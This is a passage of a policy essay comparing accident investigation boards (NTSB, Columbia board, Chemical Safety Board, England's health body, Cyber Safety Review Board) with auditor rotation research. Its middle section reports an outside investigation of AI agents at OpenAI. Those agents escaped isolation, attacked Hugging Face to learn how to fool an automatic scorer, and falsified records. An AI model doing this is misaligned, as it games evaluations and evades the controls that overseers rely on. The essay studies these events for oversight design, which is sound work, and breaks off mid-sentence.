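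In the board's simulation, an ADS-B In system would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The crew's existing system warned them about 19 seconds before impact. The board's probable cause statement, quoted by KEYT, includes the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision."

Most lawmakers wanted change, but the two chambers disagreed about what to change. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which required ADS-B In and limited the military's exemption from broadcasting its position. The Pentagon had security concerns about these requirements. On February 24, 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, but under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The bill needed 265 votes, so it failed by one.

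House committee leaders had a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which left more to the FAA. Two days after the vote, the NTSB (2026) released a letter refusing to support it, along with a comparison of the bill and the board's recommendations. The Republic reported that Homendy called the bill's requirements "watered-down" and objected to anyone presenting them as the board's own. The committees then worked with the board for several weeks and rewrote the bill. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the board agreed that the actions the new text required would, once agencies completed them, address its recommendations. The House passed that version in April by 396 to 10, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

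The board had no vote, but it was credible enough that a bill's sponsors wanted to say they were following its advice. It got them to change the text by publicly saying they weren't.

The NTSB still could not get a law passed. The House and Senate had not reconciled their bills by July, when Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps. In October the Army released its own investigation, which also recommended ADS-B In for flights over dense urban areas. The Army had finished it in May but published it only after the victims' families obtained and distributed a copy, whereas the NTSB could not have kept its findings private.

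On November 17, House and Senate leaders agreed in principle to require ADS-B In for civilian aircraft that already carry ADS-B Out. The rules for military aircraft remained unresolved (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*), although one of the two aircraft in the collision belonged to the Army. Senator Ted Cruz expected the bill to pass by the end of the year (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk*).

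Some people object to the requirement's cost. Homendy answers that the owner of a small plane can use a tablet and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, and that American Airlines has already equipped more than 300 of its aircraft. The pilots' union wants displays and alarms built into the cockpit, not just portable devices. The collision supports its case, because the helicopter's pilots carried tablets that could show nearby traffic, but they were flying low at night and probably weren't looking at them.

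### The Columbia board and NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was set up to investigate only one accident. NASA's administrator convened it within hours of the loss of the shuttle in February 2003, and some members of Congress doubted that NASA should choose its own investigators. The chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, negotiated a more independent charter and brought in more outsiders, including Sally Ride, who had also served on the Challenger commission.

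The board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern that led to Challenger and that an earlier reform had failed. The Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but the shuttle program continued to pay for much of its own safety work, so the people checking the program still depended on it for money. An agency can therefore appear to carry out a recommendation without fixing the problem behind it.

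The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own NASA's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, analyze trends, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times, and shuttle managers could not have decided how seriously to classify the foam loss of October 2002.

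NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in 2005. It gave named engineers the final say over technical requirements in their specialties. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon rerouted this authority through the engineering departments of NASA's field centers. That put it closer to the work and to people with relevant expertise, but also closer to managers with missions to deliver.

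In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both declined to approve the next shuttle launch because foam might still break off parts of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely. Their objection did not stop the launch, but it reached the top of the agency, and Griffin overruled it openly and took responsibility. On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers' warning never reached the most senior officials.

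The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely without any reforms. Better evidence is that NASA stopped flying for nearly a year when foam broke off again on the first of these flights, whereas it had kept flying after foam broke off in 2002.

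### Three boards with weaker protection

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closely follows the NTSB's model, but its budget of about $14 million a year is roughly a tenth of the NTSB's. It has five seats and can issue subpoenas but not regulations. Its best-known investigation concerned the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. Pressure or liquid levels had been abnormally high during most startups of the unit involved over the previous five years, and BP had not investigated them as near misses. Managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which was little indication of the risk of an explosion.

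Parts of industry responded to the accident board. BP paid for an independent review of its safety culture at the board's urging, and the oil industry's trade association later wrote a standard for tracking warning signs at refineries. The board had less success with the government. In 2006 it recommended a national rule on combustible dust, which can explode in factories. The workplace safety regulator started work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

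The Chemical Safety Board has also spent years defending its existence. President Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing it in his first-term budgets, but Congress kept funding it. From May 2020 until early 2022 it had only one member. In 2025 Trump's administration again proposed closing it. A board under this threat struggles to keep experienced investigators, and a company that dislikes its recommendations can hope the board will close before the company has to act on them.

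England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body places unusual emphasis on protecting witnesses. It can enter hospitals and require staff to answer questions, but the law generally forbids it from disclosing their answers. Exceptions include a High Court order and a serious, continuing risk to patients. A nurse can therefore describe a shortcut that everyone on her ward takes, and her employer generally won't see what she said. Organizations must reply in writing to the body's recommendations but don't have to follow them.

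The NTSB does nearly the reverse. It published more than 19,000 pages of evidence on the Washington collision, including interviews, so outsiders can check its reasoning. Protected testimony might have persuaded the FAA specialist to speak before she retired, but the public would have had to take more on trust. The English approach is attractive for investigating habituation because informal habits often leave no written record. A board could still publish its technical data and analysis while keeping interviews confidential.

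The English body's independence is also uncertain. In July 2025 a review commissioned by the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, as a separate branch. This would still undo the kind of separation that Congress thought essential for the NTSB in 1974, because investigators could have to examine failures by their own parent organization.

The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board had the weakest legal basis. President Biden created it within the Department of Homeland Security by executive order in 2021. Its members were government officials and private experts, some from technology companies, and it could not subpoena anyone. It nevertheless produced a severe report in 2024 on how Chinese hackers had stolen American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, finding the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft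 corrected its public account of the breach after repeated questions from the board, and its chief executive told staff to put security ahead of other work.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

### What goes with influence

| Body | Legal basis | Access to evidence | Main weakness |
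|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Statute | Subpoena | Costly recommendations can stall for decades |
| Columbia board | NASA charter | NASA's cooperation | Dissolved after its report |
| Chemical Safety Board | Statute | Subpoena | Little money and repeated threats of closure |
| England's health body | Statute | Can require answers, which it must protect | May move into the regulator |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Voluntary cooperation | Members dismissed during an investigation |

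A board does not seem to need the legal power to compel evidence in order to produce a single influential report, since the cyber board produced one without it. Microsoft cooperated, though, and a company with more to hide or less to lose might have refused. The cyber board's abrupt end suggests that a statute matters more for a board's survival than for the quality of any one investigation. Even a statute does not fully protect a board. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

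Boards have had the most effect when the recipient needed something it could lose by ignoring them. NASA could not credibly resume shuttle flights without answering the Columbia board, and Microsoft had failed to protect the email of a government that was also its customer. The FAA faced no comparable deadline on ADS-B In, so it could keep refusing while flights continued.

Follow-up probably matters too. The NTSB still publishes the status of its old recommendations, and those records made it possible to show in 2026 how often the FAA had turned down the same request. The Columbia board disbanded, so a separate task group had to check NASA's progress. The group found that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations meant to be complete before the next flight, and NASA launched anyway. Five well-known boards are too few to establish which of these features matters most, especially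 as each worked in a different industry.

None of these features leads a board to investigate earlier. Boards can investigate events in which nobody dies, as the NTSB did after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. It found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane, and that the FAA had failed to deal with repeated problems at the factory. But the blowout was hard to ignore. Thousands of close encounters near Washington produced no comparable investigation, because no single one looked like an accident. Most known AI anomalies are more like those encounters than the blowout, so a proposed AI board would need the power to investigate patterns of small events.

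## Who investigates AI incidents, and on whose terms?

The United States has no accident board for AI. When an AI agent does something alarming, its developer investigates, and outsiders see what the developer agrees to show them. The first large outside investigation took place on those terms in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It corrected the public account of why the agents attacked, but the agreed scope excluded how OpenAI's staff had handled earlier warnings, so it could not show whether the company had become habituated.

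### Six days at OpenAI

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and began work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. Their report appeared on August 26.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The investigators could not look into how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also could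 not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. That includes the alert of June 27 and the outage of July 5, two of the three warnings that reached OpenAI's staff before the break-in. But nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later, and the agreement ruled out questions about how well staff had responded.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted that this set was incomplete. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The sets overlapped somewhat, and the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts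 in total.

On their third visit, the investigators learned that a word recurring in the agents' messages was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. They had thought it referred to a phase of some project, and might have published that mistake if they had left after two days as planned.

The investigators were never able to run the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what the model would do in a similar situation.

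OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. It could redact any non-public information from their report, apart from the basic scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

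The investigators also acknowledged that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about losing future access, because an airline can't decline the next investigation.

### What the investigators established

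About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

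Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require. OpenAI had reason to welcome this estimate, since it puts part of the blame on the test, but the agents' reasoning supports it. The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

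Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. No one could have calculated this figure from the first set of transcripts, because OpenAI had picked them for signs of intrusion, which would have left out many of the agents that did not take part.

The investigators tested whether the later data was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's traffic, although many transcripts had small gaps. This check works only if the copy of the board was complete. OpenAI also supplied that copy, and the investigators thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that agents had altered it.

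About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer much more often than they tried to deceive any human. The investigators could not have detected a perfect forgery, but they argued that an agent able to produce one would probably have left behind some imperfect attempts more sophisticated than these tests, and they found none.

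### Reading the evidence with a model that took part

Three people could not have read all the evidence themselves. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even if each were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

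The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, do most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

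Sol's leniency matters more here than its carelessness. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol check the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had been.

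A second model from another developer would help measure how many deceptive acts Sol misses. Suppose Sol flags 100 acts, the second model flags 80, and 64 appear on both lists. Sol has caught 64 of the second model's 80, or 80%, so the true total is probably about 100 ÷ 0.8, or 125. This estimate will be too low if both models overlook the same subtle cases, so people would still have to read a sample of the transcripts that neither model flagged.

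### METR's own standard

METR published its proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it accepted much narrower terms. It wanted investigators to find out what drove the misbehavior and whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. For the deepest investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

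| | NTSB | METR's proposal | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The law requires it for every civil aviation accident | The developer, after its worst incidents | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| Scope | The board decides | Behavior, causes and planned fixes | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Time | A year for the Washington collision | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
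| The machine | Wreckage and recorders | Run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Records | Subpoena | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them on the last visit |
| Staff | Subpoena | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| How the machine was made | Subpoena for the maker's documents | Searches of training data | Out of scope |
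| The organization's response | In scope | Whether planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Publication | The board decides | Wants findings shared | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

METR had allowed for quicker, narrower investigations that would get basic facts to the public, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. It was a success as a first step, but the missing training data is a serious gap because without it nobody outside OpenAI can check the company's explanation of where the behavior came from.

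Even METR's full standard would not fully test for habituation, because its main questions are about the model's motives and how they arose in training. Staff interviews could reveal why on-call responders let the test continue on June 27, but only if investigators are free to ask, as the NTSB was in Washington.

### After the investigation

Anthropic reached its own agreement with METR in September 2026. METR's list of publications to November 5 includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and an evaluation of a new Claude model, but no investigation of an Anthropic incident. The list is incomplete, however, since it omits the report on OpenAI.

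METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI, where one employee from each spent three weeks attacking the company's internal system for monitoring agents. In October, METR announced that they had found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such tests can reveal a monitor's failures before an incident does, but they don't show how staff respond when the monitor works.

Future investigators may also have less written reasoning to read. The August 26 report relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to explain their motives. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and described it as less monitorable than earlier models. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make similar investigations harder.

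### What Congress asked

Members of Congress asked about much of what the investigation had left out. A July 31 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing from OpenAI and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs and called for hearings and a full congressional investigation.

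OpenAI replied to Casar on August 31 by pointing to material it had already made public, along with the METR and Redwood report. Casar wrote back that the reply was insufficient because OpenAI had still not released the logs. The exchange shows a risk that a company will cite a narrow outside investigation in response to questions the investigators had no permission to ask.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, began an investigation on September 9 as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management. Mills reported that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for documents on its policies and procedures, and complained that the company had redacted many important details from its own account. Deccan Chronicle reported that Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after detecting rogue behavior. Documents about that decision could show which alarm threshold, if any, applied on June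 27.

Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the same day to ask whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He cited the employee who had spoken to TIME and requested a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. These questions are well suited to detecting habituation. If OpenAI also disclosed how it had responded to each earlier escape, outsiders could see whether its responses had weakened.

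Both senators asked by letter, which, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a company to answer. Congress also wanted to hear from the investigators. Bernie Sanders scheduled a private briefing for senators on September 16 with Cotra among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on the incident, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future cases.

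More inquiries may follow. Johnson (2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*) reported on December 2 that House Democrats had signaled plans to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws. Congress can force a company to produce documents if it is willing to issue subpoenas, but it is less suited to studying small anomalies year after year because its attention tends to follow the news.

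### Proposals for a public investigator

The idea of an accident board for software is older than today's AI agents. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. Ezell and colleagues later listed the evidence an investigator of AI agents would need.

The Hugging Face incident brought the idea into politics. In a September 2026 Guardian article, recounted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued for a federal investigative body. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." Their proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They also noted that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage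 and records after an accident. A similar duty would be valuable for AI because companies may delete logs or shut down models before outsiders know there is something to investigate.

Lawmakers then proposed at least two boards. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Ed Markey for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. Including oversight clearly improves on the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation, because the board could examine the company's own conduct. But a board that investigated only cyberattacks would miss other serious anomalies, such as a model that secretly falsified the results of its own safety tests.

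In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, linked the proposal to a series of technology outages and noted that lawmakers were also seeking safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Support from both parties could help the board survive a change of administration. How well it countered habituation would depend on whether it could demand evidence, choose its own cases and publish without a company's permission.

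Other bills aim at prevention. A draft from the U.S. Senate (2026), posted on Senator Mark Warner's website in July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a plan to test advanced models before public release. That testing might not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Blumenthal's own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require independent audits, which could begin before anything went wrong.

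### Secrets, experts, lawsuits and politics

Developers can reasonably object that an investigation would expose trade secrets. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the excerpts in the August report. Arnold and Llerena reply that Congress could protect confidential information by law. Investigators can also read secrets without publishing them. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises, so a public board could presumably read transcripts the same way. The board, rather than the company, should then decide what to withhold from the public.

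Theft is a harder problem. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. A board that kept evidence from every major developer would be a much more attractive target, which is a good reason to leave the most sensitive data on the developers' premises.

Few people have the skills for this work. The three investigators at OpenAI still needed help from nine of the company's researchers. METR also evaluates new models, reviews risk reports and tests monitoring systems for several developers. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a public body could work with outside experts, much as the NTSB relies on engineers from the companies involved. It would need a generous budget to hire its own experts. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to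 August 2026, roughly five times the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget.

Fear of lawsuits could make staff less candid, especially since Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins could be a federal crime. Congress could keep a new board's reports out of lawsuits, as it did for the NTSB, or protect testimony, as England does for people who speak to its health investigators. Protecting an engineer who admits dismissing an alert need not stop victims from suing the company over the harm.

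A company might also face several investigations at once. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had received questions from the House, the Senate and state attorneys general. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving one agency priority, which would save time and reduce the company's temptation to tell each investigator something slightly different. But it would give whoever controls that agency more power to slow an inquiry.

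Political control may be the strongest objection to a public board, given that the Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. A statute and fixed terms would make a new board's members harder to remove, although they did not protect the NTSB's vice chairman from dismissal. A president cannot dismiss METR's staff, but METR depends on companies for access. Keeping private investigators alongside a public board would therefore be worth some duplication.

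Arnold and Llerena would have a board investigate only after a clear trigger and look only at that incident. This reassures companies that the board won't search for unrelated faults, but it could start too late, as accident boards usually do. Congress could add a trigger for patterns, such as three related near misses at one developer within 90 days. Under that rule, OpenAI's third warning, on July 5, would have triggered an investigation six days before its agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to recognize that the three warnings were related.

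## Does rotating outside reviewers keep them alert?

Outside investigators can become habituated too, especially if they keep returning to the same company. Accountants have worried about this for decades, and many countries now make companies change their auditors from time to time.

Rotating the person in charge of a review probably helps a little, while replacing the whole firm costs more and has no clear extra benefit. In a trial in India, changing who chose and paid the reviewers and checking their work led to much larger improvements. The more basic problem for AI developers is that hardly anyone is available to replace their current reviewers.

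### Familiarity and dependence

The accounting profession's international ethics code, published in IESBA's *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), uses the term *familiarity threat* for the danger that a long or close relationship will make an accountant too sympathetic to a client's interests or too accepting of its work. For example, an auditor who has approved the same odd bookkeeping six times would find it awkward to object the seventh time. An accountant who had worked with one audit client for about a decade asked INTHEBLACK, an Australian accounting magazine, whether this raised ethical issues, and the answer was yes.

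The code lists financial dependence separately, as a form of self-interest. The two often occur together, but either can exist alone. Government inspectors at a nuclear plant may grow close to its staff, even though the plant cannot fire them. A newly hired auditor barely knows the client but already hopes the client will rehire the firm.

An audit firm that rotates individuals keeps the client but puts a different partner in charge. This reduces familiarity, but the firm still stands to lose income if the client leaves. When a company has to change firms, the outgoing auditor has less to gain by pleasing it, since the work will end anyway. But the company still chooses the next auditor, who may want to please it.

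### Partners in America, firms in Europe

American law requires individual auditors to rotate, but not their firms. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step aside after five years. In August 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, asked for comments on term limits for whole firms, as Posner (2011) reported in *PCAOB Votes to Issue Concept Release Regarding Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*. The board's chairman, James Doty, wanted to offset "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor", so he was proposing rotation mainly to make auditors less dependent on their clients.

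Companies and their directors sent the board hundreds of letters, arguing that new auditors would lack experience and do worse work. The board's own research found companies in several industries could choose from only one or two big firms with the right expertise. In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid mandatory firm rotation. The following February, Doty said the board had no active project on term limits, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation*. In *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, Posner doubts that the board was ever very serious about rotation, because its members had questioned its cost and practicality from the start.

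The European Union, by contrast, requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, under a 2014 regulation that took effect in June 2016. Companies can keep the same firm for another ten years if they put the work out to tender. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) note in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that the original proposal was for six years.

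### The evidence from company audits

Researchers can't directly observe whether an auditor was alert, so they often study *accruals*, which are income or costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to make their company's results look better. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat large unexplained accruals as a sign of lax auditing.

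Italy is a good place to compare the two kinds of rotation because it has had both. Since 1975 it has made companies change audit firms every nine years, and in 2006 it began to require a new partner every six years. Horton and colleagues studied the years from 2006 to 2012. When a new partner arrived, signs of lax auditing fell by 26% to 36%, depending on the measure. A new firm brought no further improvement. Investors also seemed to trust a company's earnings more after a change of partner and less after a change of firm, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before it.

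Firm rotation may still have contributed. A partner who knows that a rival firm will soon examine the books has a reason to leave them in good order, so changing partners might work in Italy only because companies must eventually change firms too. Horton and colleagues could not test this because Italy never had partner rotation alone. They note that an American study found no benefit from changing partners, as this explanation would predict. However, they found no improvement in a firm's last year with a client, when the fear of being embarrassed by the next firm should be strongest.

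Two other Italian studies found that audits were better later in an audit firm's tenure. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found lower earnings quality in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years. According to Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that audits were best in a firm's third and last three-year term. Their explanation is that a firm can hope for reappointment after its first two terms but not after its third. The firm also knows the client best by then, so experience could produce the same pattern. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with audit firms growing steadily less alert over nine years.

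South Korea required companies to change audit firms from 2006 to 2010. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, found no significant change in unexplained accruals. Audit fees and hours rose, even at companies that did not have to change firms.

South Korea then tried a stronger rule after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding. Since 2019, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. The rule addresses the auditor's dependence on the company as well as its familiarity with it. Audit fees rose around the same time, from an average of 125 million won for listed companies in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*.

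Studies of the Korean system disagree about whether it works. Kim and Kim linked it to better financial reporting, measured by how much companies artificially smoothed their profits. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator assigned an auditor, but rose where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. This is consistent with rotation helping only when it breaks a long relationship. In an earlier scheme, Korean regulators chose auditors for selected companies, and *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) found no evidence that this improved those companies' audits.

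Rotating individual auditors leaves a loophole, because a firm can replace an outgoing partner with that partner's friend, as Chinese audit firms often do. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes a study of 4,257 pairs of outgoing and incoming auditors from 2003 to 2015. Under Chinese rules, a partner must leave a client after five years and stay away for two. Firms preferred successors who had already worked with the outgoing partner. Yet the researchers found no sign that audit quality suffered, and these successors were more likely to issue opinions that flagged a problem. A friend may be reluctant to criticize the last audit but probably also hears more about the client's troubles.

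ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, reviewed research on firm rotation and called the evidence on audit quality inconclusive. That is still a fair description.

### Factory auditors who come back

Counts of broken rules are a more direct measure than accruals. Brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labor, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers.

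Teams reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, if one of their members had audited the factory before. Factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, so a returning auditor would find fewer violations anyway. Short and colleagues controlled for this using the number of audits each factory had already had. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so returning auditors are unlikely to have been given better factories.

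Other differences mattered at least as much. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them than when the brand did. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male ones, and mixed teams 7% more. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses would roughly cancel the effect of familiarity. Teams with longer-serving members also found more, although the gains diminished with length of service. An auditing firm that wants alert teams should therefore rotate experienced auditors between factories rather than replace them with beginners.

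Nobody re-inspected the factories, so the study cannot show which reports were right. Returning auditors may have missed violations, or they may have known that some apparent violations had innocent explanations.

### The trial in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did include independent checks. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, about half of which kept the old system.

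Under the old system, many auditors made up their results. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

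For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, which suggests their incentives had been the main problem. But some cheating survived. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of the engineers' readings fell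 there.

Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. On paper, that is much stricter than Europe's ten-year limit, yet auditors falsely reported compliance 29% of the time. Rotation evidently cannot keep reviewers honest when the client chooses and pays them. The trial is weaker evidence about honest reviewers who have grown used to what they see, because Gujarat's auditors were mostly fabricating results rather than overlooking problems.

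| Part of the new system | What rotation alone supplies |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | A new reviewer, but one the client chooses |
| Flat pay from a central fund | Nothing |
| Surprise re-checks | A successor who may notice old mistakes |
| Pay for accuracy | Nothing |

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little, for example, if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. Gujarat made random assignment permanent in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a plant.

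### What a new reviewer misses

Rotation replaces a reviewer who knows the organization with one who doesn't. Cameran and colleagues found that incoming Italian audit firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, but earnings quality was still lower. The outside investigators at OpenAI had a similar difficulty and didn't correct one early misreading until their third visit.

The best length for a reviewer's term depends on how quickly reviewers learn and how quickly they become complacent. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of serious problems in the first review and 80% in the second, then loses five percentage points with each later review. Over ten reviews the average is 60%, no better than using a newcomer every time. Replacing the reviewer after every third review raises the average to about 72%, and doing so after every fifth raises it to 70%, so the exact limit matters little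 in this example.

Overlapping terms would do better. If a reviewer on a third review, who catches 75%, works alongside a newcomer who catches 60%, and they miss problems independently, together they catch

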